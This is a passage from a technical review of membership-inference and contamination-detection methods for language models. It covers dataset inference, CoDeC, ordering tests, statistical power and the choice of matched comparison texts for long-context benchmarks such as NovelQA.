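In *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) adapted dataset inference to produce AUROCs, which measure how reliably the method separates seen from unseen texts. A small p-value for one dataset does not show this. They calculated AUROCs for sentences, "paragraphs" (chunks of up to 2,048 tokens), whole documents and collections of documents. They tested Pythia models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters, taking members from the Pile's training portion and non-members from its held-out portions.

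The method computes ten features for each chunk: perplexity, perplexity of the lowercased text, a zlib score, and Min-K% at seven values of k from 5 to 60. It combines these linearly into one score, using weights fitted on 1,000 known members and 1,000 known non-members. It then compares a document's chunk scores with an equal number of chunk scores from known non-members.

For documents, which usually had fewer than 30 chunks, Puerto and colleagues used the Mann–Whitney U-test, which uses only the order of the scores. Suppose a document's three chunks score 0.56, 0.53 and 0.49, and three non-member chunks score 0.52, 0.48 and 0.47. Ranked from the highest, the document's chunks come first, second and fourth, so their ranks add up to 7. The lowest possible total is 6, and the average would be 10.5 if there were no real difference between the groups, so a total of 7 is weak evidence of membership.

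For collections, they used a t-score:

t-score = (μ − μ₀) / √(σ² + σ₀²)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the collection's chunk scores, and μ₀ and σ₀ are those of the non-members. The AUROCs below measure how well the resulting scores separate members from non-members for the larger model. The figures after ± are standard deviations over five runs.

| AUROC, Pythia-6.9B | Sentence | Paragraph | Document | Collection of 500 documents |
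|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 0.501 ± 0.003 | 0.528 ± 0.004 | 0.697 ± 0.060 | 0.943 ± 0.025 |
| HackerNews | 0.500 ± 0.003 | 0.511 ± 0.015 | 0.513 ± 0.040 | 0.709 ± 0.340 |
| Wikipedia | 0.507 ± 0.004 | 0.523 ± 0.013 | 0.560 ± 0.011 | 0.844 ± 0.132 |

On arXiv, sentences carry no usable signal and paragraphs very little, but pooling the evidence gives an AUROC of 0.697 for one paper and 0.943 for a set of 500 papers. Length helps here because the model trained on the whole text, so every chunk can contribute some evidence. The average paper has 14,222 tokens, or about seven chunks, whereas HackerNews threads average 1,575 tokens and Wikipedia articles 727, which leaves little to pool within a document.

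The collection results for those two sources are also unstable. An AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a spread of 0.34 around 0.709 means that at least one of the five HackerNews runs scored below chance. Collections from some other parts of the Pile scored at or near chance, with AUROCs of 0.55 for legal documents and 0.50 for GitHub code. The smaller Pythia model reached only 0.72 on arXiv collections. Puerto and colleagues concluded that pooling works only when the paragraph AUROC is above 0.51. Collection AUROCs ranged from 0.5 to 0.65 when the paragraph AUROC was 0.51, and from 0.6 to 0.9 when it was 0.53.

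Some of the instability probably comes from a shortage of non-members. The Pile's held-out data includes only about 4,800 arXiv papers, enough for 48 separate collections of 100, so Puerto and colleagues drew 1,000 overlapping collections. If the held-out papers happen to be slightly harder than the members, drawing more collections from the same papers cannot correct that difference.

A novel has about seven times as many chunks as an arXiv paper, but those chunks share an author, a style and a cast of characters. A novel should therefore be easier to detect than one paper but harder than a collection of seven papers.

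### Documents planted in OLMo 2

Held-out text shows whether a detector works, but not how much exposure changed the model. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) measured the change directly by repeating a 50-billion-token stage late in the training of OLMo 2 1B. The Allen Institute for AI developed this one-billion-parameter model and publishes its training data and the means to reconstruct their order. The researchers assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, mainly arXiv papers, Wikipedia pages and StackExchange posts, matched by source, length and difficulty. A coin flip decided which document in each pair would replace some of the original training data. The institute's own run used the same data except for these replacements, so it showed what the model would have been like without the planted documents.

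The main results cover 4,832 pairs in which the planted document appeared once and a search of the earlier training data found no long overlap with either document. Log-likelihood rose by 0.0221 nats per token more for planted documents than for their partners, close to the 0.02 assumed in the worked examples. The planted document gained more in 85% of pairs.

This effect was consistent but too small to identify most documents individually. How much an auditor could recover depended on the reference model. The table's third column gives the share of planted documents found at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the others. The last column gives the number of matched pairs needed for an 80% chance of detecting exposure at the 5% significance level.

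| Reference model | AUROC, one document | Found at 1% false alarms | Pairs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain loss) | 0.519 | 1.4% | not given |
| The model before this stage | 0.603 | 1.3% | 87 |
| Same data in another random order | 0.745 | 3.7% | 14 |
| Same run without the planted documents | 0.767 | 3.8% | 13 |

A real auditor would not have the last of these references. Among the scores that need no reference, Min-K% reached 0.527 and Min-K%++ reached 0.559. With the ideal reference and a separate threshold for each document type, the detection rate rose to 16.5%, largely because the method found 52% of short StackExchange posts. It found 5.5% of full arXiv papers.

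Banaei and colleagues found little benefit in scoring more than the first 4,096 tokens of a paper. For papers at least that long, the AUROC rose from 0.587 when they scored the first 16 tokens to 0.726 when they scored the first 4,096. Scoring the rest added 0.003. The formula predicts this levelling-off. They scored nothing longer than 65,536 tokens, but their results suggest that an auditor would gain little from scoring a whole novel rather than its first few thousand tokens.

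Pooling documents worked much better. With the ideal reference, comparing the average score of 10 planted documents with that of 10 unseen ones gave an AUROC of 0.949, and groups of 20 gave 0.990. The formula predicts 0.96 and 0.99, using the standard deviation of the unseen partners' scores (0.0286) and assuming that planted documents' scores vary equally. For a single document, it predicts 0.71 instead of the measured 0.767, probably because the scores are not normally distributed.

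The planted papers also made other arXiv papers easier to predict. Unplanted papers gained 0.042 nats per token, and planted papers gained only 0.023 more. Pooling cannot remove a shift shared by every document in a collection. When the researchers compared 13 unseen arXiv papers with unseen StackExchange posts, the test wrongly reported exposure in more than 99.9% of trials.

For a well-known novel, repetition may make detection easier. The effect grew almost in proportion to the number of copies, and with eight copies the method detected 79% of papers at a 1% false-alarm rate, although this figure comes from only about 100 pairs. Later training makes detection harder. Documents planted in the first 4,000 of 23,852 updates kept at most 21% of their peak gain, so a novel seen once, early in a much longer training run, might leave a weaker signal than these documents did. The experiment also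 made detection easier by starting each planted document at the beginning of a training window and scoring it in the same windows.

### A leaked question among 49 chunks

Pooling does not help detect a leaked question attached to an unseen novel. Suppose the model trained only on the 60-token question and answer, and the auditor appends them to the novel before running the procedure of Puerto and colleagues. Only the last of the 49 chunks contains anything the model has seen. Even if the leak moved this chunk from the middle of the ranking to the top of all 98 chunks in the comparison, it would pass only about 25 non-member chunks, which would change the novel's rank total by about 25. That is small compared with the total's standard deviation from chance alone, which is about 141.

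Pooling many benchmark items barely improves detection if the novels are included. In the earlier example, with a gain of 0.5 nats per token on the question and answer, the separation for one full item was 0.0015. Pooling 500 items raises it to 0.034, for an AUROC of 0.51. Pooling ten question-answer pairs without their novels gives an AUROC above 0.99.

However, a gain of 0.5 is a generous assumption. In the OLMo 2 experiment, papers reached it only somewhere between 16 and 32 copies. If one exposure added 0.022 nats per token to a question and its answer, then by the same formula, an AUROC of 0.95 would require about 1,200 leaked questions.

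Fine-tuning leaves a stronger signal. Puerto and colleagues tested Phi-2, a small model, after fine-tuning on question-answering data, and got an AUROC of 0.793 for single questions and 0.993 for groups of 20. An auditor who suspects that a model was trained on a benchmark's questions and answers should therefore pool the evidence from them across the benchmark, leaving out the documents.

### What pooling assumes

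The trained methods all need texts whose membership the auditor knows. Puerto and colleagues' linear combination and Meeus and colleagues' random forest both require examples of members and non-members. Dataset inference requires only known non-members, because the suspect texts form the other group. For a closed model, an auditor could reasonably treat famous public-domain novels as members, but unseen novels of similar age and fame are much harder to find.

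Puerto and colleagues treat chunks as an unordered set. The standard p-values for the U-test and t-test assume that the scores are independent, but scores for chunks of the same novel are correlated. If the author's style is easy for the model to predict, all 49 chunks will look slightly more like members, and the test will treat this single effect as 49 independent pieces of evidence. AUROCs measured across many documents reflect this problem, but a p-value calculated from one novel's chunks could be far too small.

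*A Statistical Framework for Training Data Auditing of Large Language Models* (Niu, Ge and Huang, 2026) deals with this dependence by calculating p-values from whole documents. The auditor scores the suspect novel and a set of unseen novels in the same way, then checks how many of the unseen ones score at least as high. With 99 unseen novels, the smallest possible p-value is 1/100, however many chunks each contains. The p-value is valid even if chunks depend on one another, provided the suspect novel would be interchangeable with the others if the model had not seen it.

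Averaging also works best when the model saw the whole text. If it trained on only five of a novel's 49 chunks, perhaps because a critical essay quoted them, the average gain falls to about a tenth. In the Phi-2 experiment, the test still classified a collection correctly when 20% of its questions had the opposite membership status, but with an even mix it was right only half the time. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) reports that its method, which does not need token probabilities, fails when the model trained on fewer than half of the suspect texts.

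Niu and colleagues use the Cauchy combination so that averaging doesn't hide a few seen passages. In its standard form, this converts each p-value p into tan(π(½ − p)), averages the results and turns the average back into a p-value. If 48 chunks have p-values of 0.5 and one has 0.001, the combined p-value is about 0.049, whereas a plain average would be 0.49. This could help an auditor find a quoted chapter, but only if the score is strong enough to give a single chunk a p-value of 0.001. In the Pythia experiments, paragraph scores barely did better than guessing.

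## Sample size and comparison texts in a benchmark audit

When a membership test on a benchmark finds nothing, the auditor usually reports "no evidence of contamination". The benchmark may be clean, or the test may have been too weak to detect contamination. To tell which, the auditor needs to know the test's power, meaning the chance that it detects contamination of a given size. Low power is a particular problem for long-context benchmarks, which often have few independent items and few suitable comparison texts.

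### The smallest fraction a test can detect

Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, calculate this power for a benchmark in which the model saw an unknown fraction α of the items. The auditor scores m independent items and compares their average with the average for clean items. The quality of the detector enters through its efficacy:

e = |mean score of exposed items − mean score of clean items| / standard deviation of clean items

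If the model saw only a fraction α of the items, the benchmark's average moves by αe standard deviations. An average over m items has a standard error of 1/√m standard deviations, so the shift equals αe√m standard errors. A one-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate reports contamination when the average lies more than 1.645 standard errors from the clean mean. To pass that line 80% of the time, the true shift has to be another 0.841 standard errors larger. The smallest detectable fraction is therefore

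α_min ≈ 2.486 / (e√m)

If the scores of exposed and clean items are normally distributed with equal variance, e is the same as the separation in the earlier worked examples and equals √2 × Φ⁻¹(AUROC), where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function.

Puerto and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.528 for passages of up to 2,048 tokens from arXiv papers, which gives an e of about 0.10. For a benchmark of 500 independent items, the formula then returns a fraction of 112%, so no amount of contamination reaches the 80% target. Even if the model had seen every item, the test would miss the contamination in about 28% of audits. For whole papers, the AUROC was 0.697, which gives an e of about 0.73 and a threshold near 15% for the same number of items.

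Even with a threshold of 15%, an audit can easily miss a leak. If the model had seen 25 of the 500 items, the better detector would report contamination about 20% of the time. Audits would find "no evidence" in 80% of cases for this contaminated benchmark and 95% for a clean one, so that result would do little to distinguish them.

These figures assume that the auditor knows the clean average exactly. In practice, the auditor estimates it from n₀ comparison texts, so Shihab and colleagues replace m with 1/(1/m + 1/n₀). With 500 suspect items and 250 comparison texts, the effective number is 167, and the better detector's threshold rises to 26%. Adding only suspect items cannot lower the threshold below 22%. With 500 suspect items and 20 comparison texts, the threshold is 78%.

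How well a test works also depends on the form in which the model saw an item. Shihab and colleagues continued training a small Pythia model on four copies each of items from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, and compared it with the same model trained further without those items. Exact copies shifted the average log-likelihood by 1.01 standard deviations, paraphrases by 0.70 and copies with shuffled words by 0.44. With 500 items, the corresponding thresholds are 11%, 16% and 25%. Training on the answers alone produced a shift of −0.01, indistinguishable from zero. A larger sample cannot help in that case, because no test can detect exposure that leaves the distribution of scores unchanged.

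An auditor might prefer a guaranteed minimum for α to a yes-or-no verdict. Shihab and colleagues derived one that needs no assumption about the shape of the score distribution, but with 512 items it never rose above zero. They estimate that certifying that a model saw 10% to 20% of the items would take between 3,500 and 79,000 suspect items and as many comparison texts.

### Many questions about few documents

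The m in the formula is the number of independent items. Shihab and colleagues group near-duplicates, paraphrases and repeated model outputs by the item they came from and count each group once. The same reasoning applies to a long-context benchmark with twenty questions about each novel. An auditor who scores the novels' text gets one score per novel. Scoring the questions without the novel gives twenty scores per novel, but these are not fully independent because the questions share characters' names and often an annotator.

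Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this kind of clustering:

effective m = m / (1 + (q − 1)r)

Here q is the number of questions per document, and r is the correlation between scores on questions about the same document. The table applies the formula to 500 questions about 25 novels, with e = 0.73 and illustrative values of r.

| Correlation r | Effective m | Smallest detectable fraction |
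|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 15% |
| 0.1 | 172 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 48 | 49% |
| 1 | 25 | 68% |

Even a weak correlation of 0.1 removes about two-thirds of the sample.

Benchmarks differ widely in how many questions they have per document. *NovelQA* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2024) has 2,305 questions about 89 English novels, or about 26 per novel. For *LongBench v2* (Bai, Tu and colleagues, 2024), annotators uploaded their own documents and wrote a question about them. The system rejected documents that overlapped heavily with earlier ones, so the 503 questions should have nearly as many separate sources. *∞Bench* (2024) has 3,946 examples, but its English novel tasks all use the same set of novels, so the extra tasks add questions without adding books.

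The thresholds below again use e = 0.73. The document counts for LongBench v2 are approximate, and a set of documents uploaded together counts as one.

| Benchmark | Questions | Distinct documents | Threshold if every question counts | Threshold if every document counts once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NovelQA | 2,305 | 89 | 7% | 36% |
| NovelQA, public-domain novels | 1,640 | 65 | 8% | 42% |
| NovelQA, copyrighted novels | 665 | 24 | 13% | 70% |
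| LongBench v2 | 503 | about 503 | 15% | 15% |
| LongBench v2, novels only | 72 | about 72 | 40% | 40% |
| LongBench v2, code repositories only | 50 | about 50 | 48% | 48% |

For source exposure, the document column applies. An auditor of NovelQA who used the number of questions as the sample size would believe that the test could detect exposure to 7% of the novels, when the model would have to have seen about a third of them for the test to detect it. For item exposure, the smallest detectable fraction lies between the values in the two columns. A leak of the complete question file is easier to detect because α is then 1.

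LongBench v2 has the lowest document-level threshold, but its documents range from novels and legal texts to tables and agent logs. Each kind needs its own comparison texts, which in effect splits the audit into several small ones.

### The formula at small sample sizes

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which matters for samples about the size of a long-context benchmark. Shihab and colleagues checked the formula by randomly splitting a collection of Wikipedia or news texts in half, training a small model further on one half, and using some of the texts to estimate e. They then calculated how many items an audit would need for 80% power when the model had seen 20% of them. In the nine trials that passed their validity checks, the formula recommended between 14 and 72 items.

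The recommended number was too low in every trial. In a typical trial it was 59% of the number needed, and the actual power ranged from 1% to 74%. In the trial with 1% power, the detector that had looked best during calibration did not work on the audit texts. In the other trials, e was fairly stable between the two sets of texts, so the error probably came from the normal approximation and a cautious significance test. The experiments did not separate these two causes.

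Simulation worked better. The researchers drew many mock audits from the calibration scores, ran the actual test on each and increased the sample size until enough of them succeeded. This gave a power of 79% to 92% in eight trials. In the ninth, where the detector had failed, the procedure returned no sample size.

The thresholds for 24 or 89 novels are therefore probably too low. If the typical shortfall applied to NovelQA, its document-level threshold would rise from 36% to about 47%. This estimate is rough because the small models had seen each training text several times and the detectors had an e of 1.7 to 3.5, far higher than we should expect for a novel seen once in pretraining.

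### What the comparison texts have to match

A larger sample makes a test more sensitive to every difference between the suspect and comparison texts, including those that have nothing to do with training. Suppose the model was trained on neither group, but the comparison novels are a tenth of a standard deviation harder to predict. A test with a nominal false-positive rate of 5% would then give a false positive 24% of the time with 89 novels in the suspect group, 72% with 500 and 99.9% with 2,305. Real contamination also produces a difference of a tenth of a standard deviation when the detector's AUROC is 0.528, so an auditor using a detector that weak cannot tell from the average score whether the difference comes from training or from other differences between the texts.

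The comparison texts need to match the suspect texts in date, genre, length and difficulty. Date affects spelling, subject matter and formatting. Genre matters because a model may predict dialogue-heavy detective fiction more easily than literary prose. In the OLMo 2 experiment, a mismatch between arXiv papers and forum posts was enough to produce false alarms in almost every trial. Length matters because a longer text gives a more precise score and may become easier to predict as it goes on. A comparison set for *SagaScale* would need English novels averaging over 250,000 tokens and Chinese ones averaging over 320,000.

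Difficulty is the hardest to match, because the auditor has to measure it with a model that was not trained on the texts. Banaei and colleagues could do this because they had the checkpoint from just before their experiment. They sorted candidate documents by how well that checkpoint predicted them and paired adjacent documents. An auditor of a closed model has no such checkpoint, and a substitute trained on the famous novels would underestimate their difficulty.

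### Newer texts as non-members

Texts published after the model's training data ends can serve as unseen texts, but a detector can then succeed just by separating texts by date. A model trained before 2023 will assign low probabilities to names and events from 2023, so newer texts get higher losses whether or not the model trained on the older ones.

The word-count classifier that Meeus and colleagues used on the Gutenberg books also worked on other collections of older and newer texts. On WikiMIA, it reached an AUROC of 0.99, and its most useful words were years, such as "2014" and "2023". On the 512-word book snippets for which Min-K% had scored 0.88 with GPT-3, the classifier scored 0.94, partly because publishers had changed how they format contractions such as "didn't". On arXiv papers from before and after a model's release, it scored 0.69, compared with 0.68 for the researchers' own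 membership method. The membership methods' scores therefore cannot serve as evidence that they detected anything other than dates, although these results do not prove that they used only dates.

Comparing texts on the same subject removes differences in topic but not in date. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage* (2025) introduced a harder version of WikiMIA that compares the pre-2017 summary of a Wikipedia article with the latest version of the same summary, so the two texts still come from different periods. A similar comparison is not possible for novels, because a new edition usually repeats nearly all of the old text.

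A closer match is possible when new texts appear frequently. Meeus and colleagues compared arXiv papers from the last month of a model's training data with papers from the month after. The word-count classifier dropped to an AUROC of 0.53, and the membership methods also performed close to chance. This approach requires a known cutoff date and many texts on both sides of it. More than 10,000 papers appear on arXiv each month, but the researchers note that sources such as crime novels are updated much less often.

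The approach fails for old novels. NovelQA's 65 public-domain books come from Project Gutenberg, and a comparison set would need other novels of the same period that no model has read. Newly digitized novels come closest, but the Gutenberg experiment showed that their wording can differ even when the publication years match. The benchmark's 24 copyrighted novels cannot serve as the comparison set either, because they are generally newer and the model may have seen them.

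Code repositories pose a different problem because they often contain code copied from one another. In a random split of the Pile's GitHub data, the held-out files shared 76.9% of their seven-token sequences with the training files. Removing the held-out files with the most overlap leaves an unrepresentative set. Meeus and colleagues could distinguish the remaining files from the training files by word counts with an AUROC of 0.68 after moderate filtering and 0.86 after strict filtering. An auditor therefore has to choose between comparison repositories that the model has partly seen and ones that differ from the repositories under suspicion.

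Running such a text-only classifier before an audit is a sensible precaution. Shihab and colleagues require it to perform close to chance, and six of their own early trials failed with AUROCs of about 0.95. The check also needs a reasonable sample size. With 89 suspect novels and 20 comparison novels, the margin of error on an AUROC near 0.5 is about ±0.14, so the check could miss a serious mismatch between the two groups. Even a precise result near 0.5 rules out only differences that word counts can detect.

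Auditors have an easier task if they suspect that only the questions and answers leaked into the training data, because they can commission new questions about the same novels, following the benchmark's original instructions. The documents then match exactly, although the new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones. This design cannot show whether the model was trained on the novels themselves, since both sets of questions concern the same books.

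### Three methods on models with known training data

*The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing* (Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert, 2026), the largest test of these methods on actual benchmarks, found that both small samples and poor comparison texts cause failures. Three methods, run on 25 models, gave the right answer in 201 of 335 cases (60%).

One of the methods was dataset inference, which compares pooled membership scores for suspect and unseen texts. Another was CoDeC, which checks whether showing the model another item from the same dataset makes it less confident. The third, post-hoc dataset inference, creates substitutes for the missing comparison texts. A generator trained on part of the suspect dataset writes new endings for other passages, and these serve as the unseen texts. One classifier uses wording to predict which endings are real, and a second uses both wording and membership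 scores from the audited model. If the scores improve the predictions, the auditor concludes that the model trained on the real text.

The table gives the results for the two experiments with the best-documented training data. The first used four parts of the Pile and four sizes of Pythia, with 2,000 documents per set. The second used three sizes of OLMo 2 and the training and test portions of GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (exam questions) and DROP (questions about short passages). Of these six portions, OLMo 2 had trained only on the training portion of GSM8K. The last row shows what an auditor would score by always answering "not trained".

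| Method | Correct on the Pile, of 32 | Correct on OLMo 2, of 18 | Main type of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset inference | 28 | 12 | False alarms when comparison texts differ from suspect texts |
| Post-hoc dataset inference | 12 | 13 | Too little text to generate convincing comparisons |
| CoDeC | 16 | 9 | Similar scores for seen and unseen portions |
| Always "not trained" | 16 | 15 | Misses all contamination |

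Dataset inference did well on the Pile, where the unseen texts came from a random split. On the OLMo 2 benchmarks, it used each benchmark's test portion as the comparison set and wrongly reported training on MMLU and DROP for all three models. Zarzecki and colleagues suggest that the portions of a benchmark differ in difficulty, style or construction. Their result shows that the most convenient comparison set, another portion of the same benchmark, can produce false positives.

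Post-hoc dataset inference failed because the generated endings were easy to spot. With 2,000 documents per set, the classifier that saw only the wording had AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.90, so the membership scores could add little. When the researchers used endings from a generator trained on nearly all of each Pile subset, the classifier's AUROCs fell to between 0.51 and 0.57, and the method's correct answers rose from 12 to 23 of 32. The method's score on OLMo 2 counts three tests as failures because GSM8K's test portion was too small to run them. CoDeC flagged every set in the Pile experiment, whether or not the model had trained on it. It could distinguish broad sources of training data from unrelated benchmarks, but not one portion of a dataset from another.

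The study also shows that a negative result does not rule out training on a benchmark. Dataset inference flagged two of three model families from commercial developers on GSM8K's training portion. It did not flag the third, Gemma 3, which also had lower CoDeC scores. Zarzecki and colleagues infer that Gemma 3 was probably not trained on that portion. The contrast with the other families somewhat supports this inference, but nobody has measured how well the test would detect such training in Gemma. In medical models with known training data, dataset inference missed the training portion of one exam benchmark every time.

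The study's benchmarks were mostly short questions and passages, and none was long-context. Long documents would give more evidence per item, but there would be far fewer of them. NovelQA, for example, has 89 novels. For dataset inference, the researchers used 250 texts per side to fit the classifier and at least 1,000 for the final test. They blamed small samples for some of the missed detections on Polish instruction data, where they had 1,150 to 1,600 examples.

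### Detection with matched texts

In *OLMO-DETECT*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of the membership signal remains when the comparison texts are as good as researchers can make them. For OLMo 2, they built matched sets of members and non-members from nine sources. Within every set, members and non-members match in word frequencies and text length, and also in date or quality where that information was available. They rejected any non-member if 20% or more of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. A word-count classifier could not separate the two groups (AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.52).

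Of 18 detection methods, the best two tied at an average AUROC of only 0.68. One was the zlib score, which is among the oldest and simplest. Min-K%++, which had gained most from length in the Pythia experiments, averaged 0.56. Purpose-built mathematics problems raised these averages considerably. The more effective methods averaged 0.86 on those problems but 0.59 on everything else, including 0.50 on academic papers.

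Under the equal-variance assumption, an AUROC of 0.59 gives an e of about 0.32. The smallest detectable fraction is then 35% for 500 independent texts and 82% for 89. However, the texts averaged only about 200 to 1,900 tokens, and detection might work somewhat better on a whole novel. All the non-members from one source totaled about 217,000 tokens, less than one average English novel in SagaScale.

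To measure the effect of a mismatch, the researchers kept the non-members and replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones. Every method's results changed significantly on at least three of seven sources, and the largest changes ranged from 0.09 to 0.42. The direction of the change was unpredictable. On web pages about mathematics, perplexity's AUROC rose by 0.29, while zlib's fell by 0.31. Poorly matched texts can therefore hide contamination or falsely suggest it, so an auditor cannot treat a result from such texts as an upper limit.

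Even with the full training data to search, Shi, Xiang and colleagues had to leave some sources out. For Wikipedia and Wikibooks, they found no unseen texts from the same source, and for arXiv, no candidate passed the overlap filter. They could at least choose members from an enormous training set to match the non-members they had found, whereas a benchmark auditor has a fixed list of suspect novels and has to find unseen books to match it.

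## Tests that reorder a dataset or add other items from it

Good comparison texts are scarce for old novels and code repositories, so some tests compare a benchmark with a changed version of itself. The ordering test shuffles the items, CoDeC puts another item in front of each one, and PaCoST rewords the questions. None of the experiments below used items as long as a novel, so most of what follows about long documents is inferred from how the tests work.

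### The ordering test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) relies on exchangeability, which means that every ordering of a dataset's items was equally likely. A model that never trained on the file should not systematically assign the published order a higher log-likelihood than a random shuffle, but training on the file may teach a model which item follows which and so raise the likelihood of the published order.

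In the simplest version, the auditor joins the items in their published order, scores the whole text, and repeats this for many shuffles:

p = (number of shuffles that score higher than the published order + 1) / (number of shuffles + 1)

The false-positive guarantee comes from this ranking. If the model never saw the file and the items are exchangeable, the published order is equivalent to another random order. When ranked with 99 shuffles, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top five. Differences in difficulty cannot bias the result, because every ordering contains the same text.

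However, 99 shuffles can never give a p-value below 0.01. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) used 10,000 shuffles for this test. Oren and colleagues need far fewer because they cut the file into shards, which are runs of adjacent items, and shuffle only within each shard:

sᵢ = log-likelihood of shard i in published order − its average log-likelihood when shuffled

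A one-sided t-test then checks whether the average of these differences is above zero. The guarantee for this version is approximate, since it assumes independent items and enough shards for the t-test to be reliable.

To measure the test's power, Oren and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter model on Wikipedia text containing ten planted test sets, most with about 1,000 items. The test missed all three sets that appeared once, with p-values of 0.16 to 0.48. For sets that appeared ten times or more, the p-values were below one in ten billion. In a second experiment, detection became reliable at about four copies.

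They also found false positives. BioMedLM was trained only on biomedical papers, so its training data could not have included MMLU, but the test gave p-values of practically zero on MMLU's European and world history questions. This is probably because neighbouring questions share a source passage, which makes the published order easier for any model to predict. Oren and colleagues suspect that at least 14 of MMLU's 57 files are not exchangeable, and Fu and colleagues doubt that exchangeability holds for coding and reasoning tasks.

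The guarantee also covers only one test at a time. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (2025) ran the sharded test on 14 models and four benchmarks and treated p < 0.05 as a sign of contamination. If all 56 model-benchmark pairs were clean, about three would still fall below that threshold by chance. False positives did little harm there because the aim was to find clean pairs to work with, but they could lead an auditor to accuse a developer wrongly.

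### Reordering whole novels

Fifty 200-token items take up 10,000 tokens, while fifty 100,000-token novels take up 5 million, or 39 times a 128,000-token context window. An auditor could still calculate a result, because Oren and colleagues score long sequences by sliding the window forward half its length at a time. But only the text just after each join could show whether the model learned the order, because with their model's 2,048-token window, the previous novel is out of view for about 98,000 of a novel's 100,000 tokens.

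The same problem arises in training. A 2,048-token training window holds about ten short items, so each window trains the model on the order of several items. With novels, only about one window in 49 would include text from two books, and it would contain the last pages of one and the first pages of the next. If the developer shuffled the documents before dividing them into windows, perhaps no window held text from two books that were adjacent in the dataset. Even a 128,000-token training window cannot hold two complete novels. The planted items averaged only 25 to 235 tokens, so it is unknown how quickly the test loses power as items get longer.

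This test cannot detect source exposure at any length. A model trained on Project Gutenberg may have seen every public-domain novel in NovelQA, but not in NovelQA's order. That training would make each novel more likely wherever it appeared in the sequence, so the gain would cancel out when comparing orders. Oren and colleagues say that their test covers only verbatim copies of a test set, not the sources used to build one.

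### Reordering only the questions

Leaving out the documents solves the length problem. A NarrativeQA question and its answer together average 14.5 tokens, so a 2,048-token window holds about 140 pairs, and 500 pairs total only 7,250 tokens. If a model trained several times on a file of questions and answers, the ordering test could plausibly detect that training.

This version still cannot detect training on the novels or on summaries of them, and it would probably miss questions that appeared one at a time in the training data, in blogs and quizzes. It could also miss a leak of the full benchmark if each training record contained a novel followed by its question, because neighbouring questions would then be 100,000 tokens apart and the model would have little chance to learn their order.

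Exchangeability becomes a problem again when a benchmark, such as NovelQA, has many questions per document. If its file keeps each novel's questions together, every model will assign a higher probability to the published order, because a character named in one question is likely to appear in the next. The auditor could treat each novel as a shard and shuffle only within it, but annotators may have written their questions in the order of the plot. Oren and colleagues ask benchmark creators to shuffle their files before release and to announce that they did so. For a benchmark with several questions per novel, this would take almost no effort and would rule out grouping and plot order as reasons for the higher probability.

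### CoDeC: adding another item

CoDeC does not depend on the order of the file. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, describe the procedure as follows:

1. Calculate the item's average log-likelihood per token on its own.
2. Put another randomly chosen item from the same dataset in front of it and calculate the average again. Count only the tokens of the original item, and skip its first ten.
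3. Subtract the first average from the second. Do this for five random choices of the added item and average the differences.
4. Report the percentage of items for which the result is negative, meaning that the added item lowered the model's confidence.

If an item averages −2.0 alone and −1.8 after another item, the added item helped, and the original item does not count towards the score. An item whose average falls from −1.5 to −1.6 does count. The reasoning is that an item from an unfamiliar dataset gives the model information about the dataset's format, style and vocabulary. A model trained on the dataset has already learned these, and the added text may disrupt its recall of memorized passages.

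Zawalski and colleagues tested CoDeC on 13 models with known training data. It separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUROC of 0.999, compared with 0.896 for zlib, 0.785 for Min-K% and 0.757 for plain loss. These scores are for ranking whole datasets, so the 0.999 doesn't measure how well CoDeC identifies a single item.

The seen datasets were parts of large training collections, such as Wikipedia and arXiv, while the unseen ones included newer benchmarks, product reviews and an internal chat log. Differences in date and source, which inflated other detectors' results, may also have inflated CoDeC's. CoDeC did much worse when Zarzecki and colleagues compared portions of the same dataset. Zawalski and colleagues themselves say that a high score does not prove that a model was trained on a dataset, because training on closely related text can also cause one. After they fine-tuned a model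 on MMLU questions, it also scored high on MMLU questions it had not seen.

In one case CoDeC did tell two portions of a dataset apart. It gave a Qwen 2.5 model a score of 100% on GSM8K's training portion and 27% on its test portion. The model's developer had deliberately trained on the training portion and removed questions that overlapped heavily with the test portion.

Scores also depend on the type of model. GPT-OSS 20B scored above 99% on every dataset, apparently because chat training had made it poor at predicting ordinary text. A 253-billion-parameter Nemotron model scored below 20% on every benchmark, which may reflect its size more than clean training data. Zawalski and colleagues therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset as well as treating scores above 80% as a warning.

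### CoDeC on long documents

The CoDeC experiments used short texts. Zawalski and colleagues cut books and articles into chunks of 600 characters, or roughly 150 tokens, and treated each book as a dataset. An auditor could check a novel for source exposure in the same way, since 100,000 tokens would give almost 700 chunks. But the only individual books in the main experiment were three unseen ones, so the auditor would have no score from a seen novel for comparison. One of the three, *Colonial Memories*, was among the highest-scoring unseen datasets, which scored up to 60%. The researchers attribute this to the other old books in the models' training data, so an auditor would have the same problem with public-domain novels.

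Scoring complete items is harder. Two 100,000-token novels don't fit in a 128,000-token window, and even in a larger window, averaging over the whole target would dilute the benefit of the added novel. Suppose that an unrelated novel raises the log-likelihood of each of the target's first 1,000 tokens by 0.1 and then stops helping, because the model can by then infer the style from the target itself. Over 100,000 tokens, the average gain is 0.001. If the longer input also lowered every token's log-likelihood by 0.002, the net change would be negative. CoDeC counts only the sign of the difference, so even this tiny drop would make every novel count as contaminated, whether or not the model had trained on it.

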